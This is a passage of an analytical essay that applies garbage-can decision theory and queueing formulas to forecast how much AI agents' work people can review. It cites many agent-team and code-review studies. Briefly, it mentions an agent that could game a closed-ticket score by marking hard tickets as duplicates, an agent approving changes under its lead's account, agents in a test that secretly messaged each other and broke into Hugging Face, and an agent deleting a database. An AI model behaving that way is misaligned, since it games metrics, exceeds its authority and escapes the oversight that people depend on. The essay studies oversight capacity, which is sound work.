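*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks covering finance, web research, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and planning in Minecraft. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budgets equal across 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

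In independent teams, agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralized teams, the agents debated, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some debate. The last column below shows how often each team failed compared with a single agent, calculated from the average success rates.

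| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define the factor of 17.2 for independent teams as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimated from the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. The factor did not significantly predict success once they had accounted for their other measures.

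*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents these factors alongside a simple formula for failure, in which agents make independent errors and a central checker catches a fixed share of them. A forecaster can't use the factors to estimate that share. Under the formula, a team of four can fail at most four times as often as one agent, and the teams behind the main results had no more than four agents, so 17.2 is too large to be a ratio of failure rates. The 74% catch rate that the two factors would imply (1 − 4.4/17.2) is therefore not a usable input.

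The number of failed tasks is a better basis for estimating problem arrivals. On these benchmarks, an independent team would leave about 63 of 100 tasks unsolved and a single agent about 53. If every failure comes back as a new complaint, an independent team creates about ten more problems per 100 tasks than a single agent. Centralized and decentralized teams create almost the same number as a single agent.

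Checking may also affect the access structure. If a lead agent catches a mistake before the work leaves the team, the problem stays with the ticket that produced it, as under specialized access. A mistake that nobody catches can come up in any later ticket, which is closer to unsegmented access. This is an interpretation, because Kim and colleagues did not track errors across tasks.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on finance, where agents could study revenue, costs and the market at the same time. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams did 70% worse. Extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, and this was the finding that held up best under further statistical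 checks.

Regrouping agents can affect performance as much as adding them. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 percentage points on the ProgramLab benchmark, but which arrangement was better depended on the task. In the model, this difference belongs in the decision structure, which is unsegmented for one group and closer to specialized for separate teams. The experiment doesn't show that either structure is better in general, so the forecaster should enter the one that the department actually uses.

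A forecaster also can't assume that agents will behave the same way after a reorganization. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept simulated traders' values, costs and instructions the same in every run and changed only the rules of exchange, and the markets reached different results. A movement rule measured in a department where agents choose their own tickets may therefore be wrong after the company starts assigning tickets.

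### From a solve rate to a solution coefficient

Lattimer and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a phased organization solved 18 (78%). Agents working together tended to settle on one line of reasoning too early, so the phased organization had them explore alternatives before a team checked each promising answer. Chance could explain some of the five-problem gap between the team of four and the phased organization, but it is less likely to explain the ten-problem gap between the independent agents and the phased organization.

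Better structure should raise the solution coefficient, because agents turn more of their effort into solved problems. To see by how much, take the 1972 organization under moderate load, in which 20 problems need 44 units of energy. The conversion requires five assumptions:

1. All ten participants are agents, and they supply the same 110 units over the run as the participants did in 1972.
2. The solution coefficient equals the solve rate, so agents that solve 35% of problems have a coefficient of 0.35.
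3. The department's problems are as hard for its agents as the 23 mathematics problems were for GPT-6.1 Sol.
4. Structure changes only the coefficient and has no effect on movement, access or arrivals.
5. Each structure uses the same amount of energy on a problem.

| Organization | Solution coefficient | Effective energy | Share needed for all 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0.35 | 38.5 | 114% |
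| Team of four | 0.57 | 62.7 | 70% |
| Phased organization | 0.78 | 85.8 | 51% |

The same share was 33%, 67% and 100% under the light, moderate and heavy loads in the 1972 model. On these assumptions, changing the department's structure would move it from worse than a heavy load to between a light and a moderate one.

The fifth assumption is the weakest. If the phased organization spends 2.2 times as much energy on each problem as independent agents do, its advantage disappears, because 0.78 divided by 2.2 is about 0.35. Increases of that size are common. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 building software alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. The centralized teams that Kim and colleagues tested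 took 3.8 times as many turns as one agent and solved about the same share of tasks.

An experiment that holds computing constant gives a safer estimate. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learn from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and share information. The teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Their strongest member working alone scored 48.8%, which rose to 58.7% when it was given as much computing as the whole team.

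At equal computing, the solve rate rises by a factor of 66.7 ÷ 58.7, or 1.14. If 0.6 is the right coefficient for an agent working alone, and the coefficient rises in proportion to the solve rate, good teamwork raises it to 0.68. Effective energy then rises from 66 to 75 units, and the share of it that problems need under moderate load falls from 67% to 59%. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one in the table.

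Even 0.68 may be too high for an organized anarchy. Zou found that teams gained most on benchmarks where they could tell correct from incorrect reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. People and agents who don't understand why their methods work often can't recognize a right answer. A forecaster should therefore expect teamwork to raise the coefficient least in the departments that fit the theory best.

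### Twelve times as many customers

A department's load also depends on how its agents respond when demand changes. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town with 100 agents and 762 businesses, based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and wages. Most of the 91 runs covered two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers usually ran each condition with nine random seeds.

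When the number of tourists rose from 0.5 to 6 per hour, businesses' revenue rose by a factor of 4.62. Wages rose by a factor of only 1.03, which was not statistically significant, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices whether demand was low or high. The increase in revenue, about 1.05 million rupees, almost exactly matched the increase in tourists' spending, while revenue from other sources stayed at just over 200,000 rupees.

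Given this result, a forecaster who expects demand to grow should raise the number of problems entering the model to match, without assuming that agents will work harder, change their priorities or ask for help. The forecaster should add energy only where a known rule supplies it, such as one that adds copies of an insurer's claims agents after a hailstorm. The predicted load will therefore be heavier than for a department that adapts by itself.

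The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Owners called the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run with 28,000 tool calls, and the researchers acknowledge that the town's design made prices sticky. They did not test whether a reminder that wages could rise would have changed the outcome. The extra tourists also don't seem to have overloaded anyone, so we can't learn from the town how agents decide when they have more problems than they can handle.

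Agents in the town also wasted effort, which would lower the solution coefficient. Their attempts to invite another agent to talk failed 97% of the time, mostly because of a limit on the number of conversations. They kept trying even though the error message was clear about the reason. The researchers chose this limit, but companies' systems have limits too, and a forecaster can count how often agents repeat an action that has just failed.

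Replacing the model Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Vaid also found differences between models, so a forecaster should set the inputs again whenever a department changes its model.

### One set task and many occasions to decide

Researchers gave most of the agents in these experiments one task each, so those agents never had to choose between a broken log-in, a contract renewal and a complaint about headquarters. The theory is mainly about that choice, which leaves the movement rule with the weakest evidence of any input. The AI Village and the town gave agents more freedom, but neither gave them a queue of decisions with unsolved problems attached.

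A company can fill this gap by testing its own agents. Lattimer and colleagues point out that a manager can replay agents, unlike people, from the same starting point. A forecaster could give a copy of the department's agent the same ten open tickets 100 times, shuffling the list each time and recording which ticket the agent takes. If the agent takes whichever ticket is at the top 80 times, the simulation should pick tickets by their order in the list. If it usually takes the ticket nearest to completion, the 1972 rule is a fair description of its behavior. Repeating the test while showing the agent other agents' choices would measure herding.

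The experiments on structure also give reason to doubt that the theory will fit at all. The phased organization had one goal, a fixed sequence of work and a check on each answer, which left little of the disorder that the theory describes. It solved more than twice as many problems as independent agents, so companies have a strong incentive to organize their agents similarly. If they do, a queueing model or the project's own plan will probably forecast better than a garbage can model.

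But in each of these experiments, one group of researchers chose both the goal and the structure. In the product group, each of the 40 projects could organize its own agents perfectly, but a complaint about slow search results could still pass from one project to the next. The forecaster can represent this by treating each well-run project as a single participant with higher energy and using the garbage can model only for decisions that involve several projects. The coefficient should then stay the same, because raising it as well as the energy would count the improvement twice.

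### Inputs that only the firm's logs can supply

A forecaster has to use a particular department's own records to find out how many complaints it receives and who deals with them, because no experiment can provide these inputs.

| Input | What to take from the logs |
|---|---|
| Problem arrivals | New faults and complaints each week, with duplicates merged and faults caused by agents' own changes counted separately |
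| Arrival of choice opportunities | Tickets, pull requests and approval requests that required a decision |
| Energy per problem | Hours of work on each kind of problem, including problems that agents gave up on |
| Participants' energy | Hours that each person and each running copy of an agent spent on decisions |
| Access structure | The tickets to which people and agents actually attached each kind of problem |
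| Decision structure | The people and agents that worked on each kind of ticket, and the credentials that agents could reach |
| Solution coefficient | The share of working hours spent on changes that removed a fault and that nobody later reversed |

Hours are a convenient unit of energy, but an agent and a person may get very different amounts done in an hour. The forecaster can compare how long each takes on similar tickets and convert between agent hours and person hours. The forecaster needs to record hours for human review separately, because agents can't supply them.

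The forecaster can't determine both the energy per problem and the solution coefficient from the same logged hours. Suppose agents spent 100 hours solving 20 problems, including 40 hours on failed attempts. The forecaster can enter either five hours per problem with a coefficient of 1 or three hours with a coefficient of 0.6, since both give the same load. Entering five hours with a coefficient of 0.6 would count the failed attempts twice and make the department look much busier than it is.

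The records should also cover more than two weeks if they are used to set the inputs for a whole quarter. In the simulated town, 21% of agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking within two weeks, and 45% had done so after twelve, although only four runs lasted that long.

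## How much of the agents' work people can review

A department can add agents much faster than it can add hours of human review, so managers need to forecast what share of the agents' work people will review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is easier to use for this than a garbage can simulation. It requires only three numbers, two from the department's logs and one that the manager chooses.

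### Why delays grow so fast near full capacity

Suppose one person reviews agents' proposals and spends an average of three minutes on each. The reviewer's service rate is then 20 proposals an hour. If the arrival rate, the number of proposals that reach the reviewer each hour, stays above 20, the backlog grows without limit. Delays become long well before the arrival rate reaches 20.

Proposals arrive unevenly. Five may come in one minute and none in the next twenty, and the reviewer can't use the idle time to review proposals that haven't arrived yet. As the arrival rate approaches the fastest rate at which the reviewer can work, the reviewer has less spare time to clear one backlog before the next forms.

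The simplest standard model assumes that proposals arrive independently and at random, and that most reviews are short but a few are long. The average time from a proposal's arrival to the end of its review is then 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

| Proposals arriving per hour | Average time in review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3 |
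| 18 | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.5 | 2 hours | 39 |

One extra proposal an hour makes little difference at 10 an hour, but at 18 it doubles the delay.

Delays also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = [load / (1 − load)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time

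Here the load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. At 18 proposals an hour, the load is 0.9 and the first factor is 9. If every review takes exactly three minutes, c² is 0 and a proposal takes 16.5 minutes on average from submission to the end of its review. If c² is 1, as in the table, it takes 30 minutes. If a few very long reviews raise c² to 3, it takes 57 minutes, even though the average review still lasts three. Agents that finish and submit their work at the same time will lengthen the delay further.

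### The garbage can as a set of queues

*Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) rebuilds the garbage can model from queues like this one. Problems arrive at random, and whoever is free first takes the next one. Nobody moves between choices looking for the one closest to completion, so the model leaves out much of the 1972 theory. But its results come from formulas that a forecaster can check by hand.

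In the basic version, people eventually solve every problem. Glynn and colleagues then let the organization drop problems that have waited too long or when the queue is full. Dropping problems sooner makes the average time shorter and more predictable, but the organization solves fewer of them. Glynn and colleagues give the example of a telephone operator who seems to disconnect a long call by accident but does it to take several short ones. An agent whose score depends on closed tickets could do much the same by marking hard tickets as duplicates.

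Glynn and colleagues count dropped problems as decisions by oversight or flight, which is looser than the 1972 definitions. A dropped problem may not have moved to another choice opportunity, so a forecaster should record it only as unsolved.

The most important result for human review is that adding agents doesn't shorten the delay when a manager has to approve every solution. Suppose 18 problems an hour are shared equally at random among three agents, each of which can solve 10 an hour. An agent takes an average of 15 minutes to solve a problem, including the wait. A manager who can approve 20 solutions an hour adds an average of 30 minutes. Doubling the number of agents to six cuts their average time to about 9 minutes, but the manager's approval still adds 30.

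Approval also makes the total time less predictable. With three agents, the standard deviation rises from 15 minutes to 34, because solutions from separate queues must then pass through a single queue. Glynn and colleagues suggest giving the people who solve problems enough information to make the approval step unnecessary.

Teams, by contrast, make completion times more predictable. In the model, team members each do part of every problem in turn. Three agents working this way still take an average of 15 minutes, but the standard deviation falls to about 9 minutes because fast and slow steps partly cancel out. Adding the manager's approval raises the standard deviation to 31 minutes, so most of the variation comes from the manager. The model assumes that handing work over takes no time, which is optimistic for agents that must read one another's notes.

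Glynn and colleagues also conclude that skipping some approvals saves time, which is true if the manager keeps working at the same speed. If agents send only half of the 18 solutions an hour for approval, each one spends about 5 minutes with the manager instead of 30. But the paper's formulas contradict its text, because they make the manager's queue longer as agents send fewer solutions. The manager in this example would also count as overloaded under those formulas, despite receiving 9 solutions an hour and being able to approve 20.

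The paper's stated assumptions also undermine the conclusion. Under them, the manager slows down in proportion to the work skipped and so stays equally busy. At half speed, the manager approves 10 solutions an hour, and each of the 9 that still need approval takes an average of an hour. The average delay across all 18 is still 30 minutes. A company that skips half its approvals and fills the manager's freed time with other work should expect no gain in speed.

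### Calculating the reviewed share

A manager can turn the formula for delay around to find how many proposals a person can review. If the reviewer handles *r* proposals an hour and the average time in review must stay at *W* hours, the reviewer can accept *r* − 1/*W* an hour. If agents send *a* proposals an hour, the limit is:

reviewed share = (*r* − 1/*W*) / *a*

If the result exceeds 100%, the share is 100%. With 20 reviews an hour and a half-hour target, the reviewer can accept 20 − 2 = 18 proposals an hour.

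| Proposals agents send per hour | Highest reviewed share |
|---|---|
| 18 | 100% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 180 | 10% |

Raising the manager's time limit from half an hour to four hours helps very little. The reviewer can then accept 19.75 proposals an hour, so when 36 arrive each hour, the share accepted rises only from 50% to 55%.

The formula assumes that the department chooses which proposals to send without checking how long the queue is. A department that checks can do slightly better. Suppose it sends everything to review at 36 an hour, but the queue holds only 10 items, including the one under review, and turns away the rest. With a load of 36/20 = 1.8, the standard result is:

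share turned away = (1 − 1.8) × 1.8¹⁰ / (1 − 1.8¹¹) = 44.5%

The reviewer examines the other 55.5%, and those proposals spend an average of 26 minutes in review. Both figures are better than the formula's because the reviewer is almost never idle. Reviewing more than 20/36, or 55.6%, of proposals would require faster reviews or more reviewers.

The department must decide separately what happens to proposals turned away from the queue. If they take effect anyway, 44.5% of the agents' changes are unreviewed. If the department discards them, a person reviews every change that takes effect, but much of the agents' work is wasted. If agents keep resubmitting them, the arrival rate rises and a larger share of proposals is turned away.

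*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand for review grows at a steady compound rate while capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of proposals admitted for review falls towards zero at the same rate. For example, if proposals start at 36 an hour and grow by 10% a month, the share reviewed falls from 50% to 16% in a year, even if nobody changes the review policy.

### What overloaded reviewers do

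A reviewer who receives 36 proposals an hour and can review 20 has to let some wait, spend less time on each, or review only some of them.

If the reviewer lets the excess proposals wait, the backlog grows by 16 an hour and reaches 128 after an eight-hour day. Delay keeps choice opportunities open, as a heavy load did in the 1972 simulation. While a proposal waits, people may take their complaints to another ticket. If the reviewer approves the proposal after the complaints have moved, the decision is by flight.

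To review all 36 within the half-hour target, the reviewer would have to finish 38 an hour, or one every 95 seconds. At 180 an hour, each proposal would get 20 seconds. Such short reviews make decisions by oversight more likely, because there is less time for complaints about a proposal to arrive.

When people review fewer of the agents' proposals, more take effect without review. In garbage can theory, those with no problem attached are decisions by oversight. But an unreviewed proposal that solves a problem is still a decision by resolution, so a forecaster can't infer how many problems the department solves from the share of proposals people review.

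Bartolucci and Vivo show that a sensible reviewer would look more briefly and review fewer items at the same time, even without fatigue or carelessness. In their model, time spent on one proposal delays everything behind it, so a longer queue makes each minute of review more costly. The reviewer examines a proposal only if its estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue / (reviewer's skill × cost of a missed error)

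In one example, making risky work more common lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. For a proposal with a 50% chance of error, the formula cuts the review from 46 minutes to 13. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction is worrying because people check each proposal less when more of the work is risky.

### How people review agents' work in practice

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual reviewers, found signs that people took longer to get to agents' code and looked at it more quickly as they reviewed more of it. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the median time between submission and review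 rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews.

The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the comments in the same data had not become less specific, less varied or less useful as instructions.

Another study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that the reviewed share had risen. More than half of the agent-written changes accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the figure was close to 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. So a falling reviewed share isn't inevitable, at least where projects can refuse work. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked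 for it, compared with 21.5% for human changes. The result can reverse depending on whether that person counts as an independent reviewer.

Studies also disagree about how much people discuss agents' work. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' changes than of people's, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly more. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 79.1% of 364 accepted changes had no visible exchange with a reviewer and no reviewer edits, though a person may have read them and found nothing to add. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), only 1.3% of changes AI wrote alone closed without any comment or review, but most changes a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Putting a person's name on a change may therefore reduce the attention it gets.

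A company's records can fail to show how much of its agents' work people reviewed. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies Bashi AI, a fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October, the company required somebody other than the author to approve every change to its main code. All 263 changes in the next two weeks had that approval, but for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and had left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which.

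Accepted changes at Bashi AI rose from 45 to 129 a week, while the median time from submission to acceptance rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. This looks like a queue approaching its capacity, but the company also changed its tests and its way of merging code during those weeks. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody would make a further fix, tracked in a separate ticket. The system recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix, which makes them decisions by flight in the garbage can model.

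The median at Bashi AI was 6.5 approvals per reviewer per day, so 20 an hour is far too high an assumption for some kinds of work. Manji also cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing each one would take 250 people working at 20 an hour for six hours a day, or more than 4,600 people at 6.5 a day.

People may review an agent's code carefully and still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading secret files, without close review. Of all the developers, 69% said line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. The sample was not representative, and the developers described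 their own behaviour, but the forecaster should still calculate the share reviewed separately for code and for actions.

People who frequently approve agents' requests don't necessarily trust the agents. The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that inadequate review by users had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

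The reviewer's capacity may also decline over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. The paper bases this on earlier research and doesn't measure the effect on reviewers of agents. If weaker skills reduced the service rate from 20 to 16 an hour, the reviewed share at 36 proposals an hour would fall from 50% to 39%.

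### Remedies, with numbers

All the shares below keep the half-hour target.

| Change | Reviewed share at 36 an hour | Reviewed share at 180 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| A second reviewer on the same queue | 100% | 21% |
| AI help that shortens a review from three minutes to two | 78% | 16% |
| Review by risk | 50% | 10% |
| A limit of 18 proposals an hour | 100% of those sent | 100% of those sent |

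Adding reviewers is the most dependable remedy, and it works best if they share a queue. At 36 proposals an hour, proposals take an average of 30 minutes to get through review if two reviewers have separate queues, but 16 minutes if they share one. At 180 an hour, ten reviewers with a shared queue bring the average down to 5 minutes. The number of reviewers still has to grow almost as fast as the number of proposals. A shared queue also requires every reviewer to be able to handle every proposal. Where that is impossible, a few people who can cover two specialties recover much of the benefit, according to research cited by Glynn and colleagues. Their rule of thumb is that the number of these people should be the square root of the number of specialists, so a department with 16 specialists would want about four.

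Choosing which proposals to review by risk doesn't raise the share reviewed, but it can make each review more valuable. Suppose 18 of the 180 proposals that arrive each hour account for 80% of the possible losses. A reviewer who examines 18 proposals at random covers 10% of those losses, while one who examines the 18 risky ones covers 80%. If half of the reviewer's choices are wrong, coverage falls to 41%. Risky proposals probably also take longer to review. At nine minutes each, the reviewer can take on fewer than five an hour, which covers only about 21% of the losses even with perfect choices.

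Software that sends people only its low-confidence cases has the same limit. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the review queue is stable only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers together can handle them. Two reviewers who each handle 20 cases an hour could take less than about 22% of 180 proposals an hour. When the software in that paper would exceed the reviewers' capacity, its allowed error rate rises so that fewer cases go to them. A risk threshold may therefore reflect the size of the review team rather than the actual danger, so managers have reason to check how it was set.

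Wu and colleagues found that half of the developers they studied required extra human review for high-risk changes. But for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did, so requiring extra review doesn't guarantee that the review is careful.

AI can help reviewers by summarizing a proposal, running tests and pointing out likely errors. The time it saves is easy to overestimate, because the same people have to fix the errors that get missed. If AI help shortens a review from three minutes to two but lets through faults in another 4% of proposals, and each fault takes 30 minutes to repair, the average time per proposal, including the extra repairs, rises from 3 minutes to 2 + (0.04 × 30) = 3.2 minutes.

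Manji points out that a person who checks a review agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent does. If the review agent approves proposals that no person sees, the share of work that people review hasn't risen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect.

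A limit on new proposals protects reviewers most directly, and software can enforce it. If agents may send only 18 proposals an hour, one person can review them all. How much the department loses depends on what the agents leave out. It loses little if they combine small changes or stop suggesting trivial ones, although combined changes take longer to review. But if they would otherwise have sent 180 useful proposals an hour, the limit blocks nine tenths of them.

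In *Aspects of Garbage Can Processes* (2025), researchers at the Hebrew University simulated a different remedy by adding an "expediter" to the 1972 model. In each period, the expediter spends energy on finishing the two choices closest to a decision. This left fewer problems unsolved in some situations. But the expediter adds a total of 55 units of energy to the 110 that the other participants supply, so some of the improvement may come from the extra energy rather than from how the expediter uses it.

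Adding 50% more capacity to a review queue would raise the service rate from 20 to 30 proposals an hour. If 36 proposals arrived each hour, the share reviewed would rise from 50% to 78%. Working first on the proposals nearest completion wouldn't raise that share further, but it would shorten the average wait. If three proposals need 1, 3 and 15 minutes, a reviewer who starts with the shortest finishes them after an average of 8 minutes, compared with 17 minutes in the reverse order. But in a queue that never empties, the long proposals may wait indefinitely, and they may be the ones that most need a person's attention.

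### Davenport's case against large swarms

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, used to advocate keeping a person in the loop. In a video transcript published in June (Shimabukuro, 2026), he said that agents now work much faster than people and that human review had become "very cursory". By September, he was arguing in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that people, not other agents, must do the monitoring.

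Davenport doesn't explain where the figure of ten comes from, and the queueing formula gives no fixed number of agents. One reviewer who can accept 18 proposals an hour could examine every proposal from ten agents that each send 1.8 an hour, or from 100 agents that each send one every five and a half hours.

Two other speakers in the same video preferred to place people more selectively. Monica Caldas said her company had started with people at "every other step" and had learned to put them "at the right places, not in every place", and George Westerman gave similar advice. The calculation for review by risk partly supports them, since one person who examines the right 10% of proposals could cover 80% of the possible losses.

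Random sampling can also show how often agents make mistakes. A reviewer who examines 18 proposals an hour sees 144 in an eight-hour day. If 5% of proposals contain errors, a random sample of 144 will usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true rate. Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one proposal in 1,000 would destroy important data, the reviewer has about an 87% chance of seeing none of them that day.

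Davenport's best argument is that a reviewer who sees only formal proposals misses what agents do outside the review queue, including every message they send each other. He describes a test in which OpenAI had meant 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The number of pairs that could exchange messages grows from 45 with ten agents to more than 700,000 with 1,200.

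Sampling by risk also fails if the department judges risk by an agent's assigned task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work in a test system, so its task would have looked harmless. A rule requiring a person to approve every deletion of a storage volume would have sent that command to review, provided the agent's credentials could not bypass the rule.

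## Testing forecasts against real decisions

A manager can check a forecast of the reviewed share by counting approvals. Forecasts of how many decisions will solve a problem are harder to check, and researchers have rarely used garbage can theory to make them. Glynn and colleagues note that researchers often invoke the theory but rarely study it, and have relied more on simulations than on real organizations. The most specific forecasts are still those in the 1972 paper, and nobody seems to have tested them.

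### Universities that run short of money

Cohen and colleagues ended their paper by applying the simulation to American colleges whose resources were shrinking. They divided the colleges by size and wealth and estimated the share of decisions that would solve a problem in good times, early in bad times, and later in bad times.

| Type of college | Good times | Early bad times | Later bad times |
|---|---|---|---|
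| Large, rich | 68% | 21% | 65% |
| Large, poor | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Small, rich | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Small, poor | 54% | 61% | 62% |

Cohen and colleagues thought the fall from 68% to 21% might explain why presidents of large, rich universities were discontented. Large, poor universities did about as badly in early bad times, but they had fallen from a lower starting point.

By contrast, small, poor colleges would solve problems slightly more often, and their ten choices would stay open for a total of 52 periods instead of 83. This forecast would be especially useful to test because it isn't common sense that a shortage of money makes a poor college decide faster.

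The forecast for small, rich colleges is hard to believe. A real college is unlikely to go from solving a problem with every decision to solving none, then back again. The simulation produces this jump because a moderate load pushes an unsegmented organization over a threshold.

The paper also predicted that, if the model was valid, magazines in the 1970s would print articles about how "President X" took over a large, rich university and guided it to "peace" and "progress". In the simulation, the improvement happens without any president. The peace is also partly only apparent, because between early and later bad times, the time that problems spend attached to open choices falls from 210 periods to 57, but the time they spend waiting for a choice rises from 23 to 60.

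### The assumptions behind the university forecasts

The simulation needs a load, an access structure, a decision structure and an energy distribution for each type of college at each stage, which makes 48 settings. Cohen and colleagues measured none of them. They worked them out from a chain of assumptions about slack, the gap between an organization's resources and the demands on it:

1. When money runs short, problems take up more of the available energy, so the load rises. It later falls again, because staff have fewer jobs to go to elsewhere and the college attracts fewer people with problems to raise.
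2. Slack protects the parts of a college from one another. As it shrinks, access becomes more hierarchical.
3. Problems become more interrelated, which makes the decision structure more hierarchical too.
4. A weaker job market evens out the outside demands on important and less important people, so their energy becomes more equal.

For a large, rich university, these assumptions give the following inputs.

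| Input | Good times | Early bad times | Later bad times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Light | Moderate | Light |
| Access structure | Specialized | Hierarchical | Hierarchical |
| Decision structure | Unsegmented | Hierarchical | Hierarchical |
| Energy | Important people have less | Important people have less | Equal |

Cohen and colleagues assumed that the load would become light again, and this assumption led to more solved problems in the simulation. The recovery to 65% therefore doesn't depend on the university getting its money back.

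The results for the other colleges show how much a single assumption matters. In early bad times, giving everyone equal energy would raise the large, rich university's share from 21% to 31%, and giving important people more energy would raise it to 38%. With equal energy, a light load would raise the 31% to 65%, and specialized access would raise it to 62% even under a moderate load. If the shortage of money had left access specialized, as in good times, most of the fall might not have happened.

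Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the forecasts depended on many assumptions and that different assumptions would lead to different results. They presented the exercise to illustrate how somebody might use the model. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means the 68%, 21% and 65% figures are not evidence that the theory can predict anything.

A proper test would have followed real universities for several years and recorded which problems their decisions solved. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) is the nearest study. It examined how one university set its budgets, comparing a bureaucratic account of budgeting with one in which coalitions compete, and found that coalitions were easiest to detect when resources were relatively scarce. It didn't measure whether decisions solved problems, so it can't confirm or refute the forecasts.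 But it suggests that a forecaster should consider a bargaining model when a company cuts its budget for AI agents, because people may then fight for what they want more deliberately than garbage can theory assumes.

### Four people, eight choices and 16 problems

Knudsen and colleagues tested part of the simulation with real people in place of the simulated participants. In late 2011, they ran the experiment in Odense and Venice with 64 people in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of ten periods. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first eight periods of a round.

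Participants saw each open choice as a box on a screen, with one bar for the effort it needed and another for the effort the group had put into it. In every period, each person chose one box to work on. Any participant could work on any choice, but problems had hierarchical access to choices and moved between them according to the computer's rules. Each participant received €7 and a chance to win €14. The chance increased with the number of problems their group solved.

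When people had at least two open choices, they followed the 1972 rule 57% of the time by picking the one with the smallest energy deficit. They picked the one with the largest deficit 34% of the time and did something else the other 9%. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person will do next.

It did better at predicting the results for whole groups. Knudsen and colleagues compared the groups with a simulation in which everyone followed the rule and another in which everyone chose at random.

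| Average per round | People | 1972 rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
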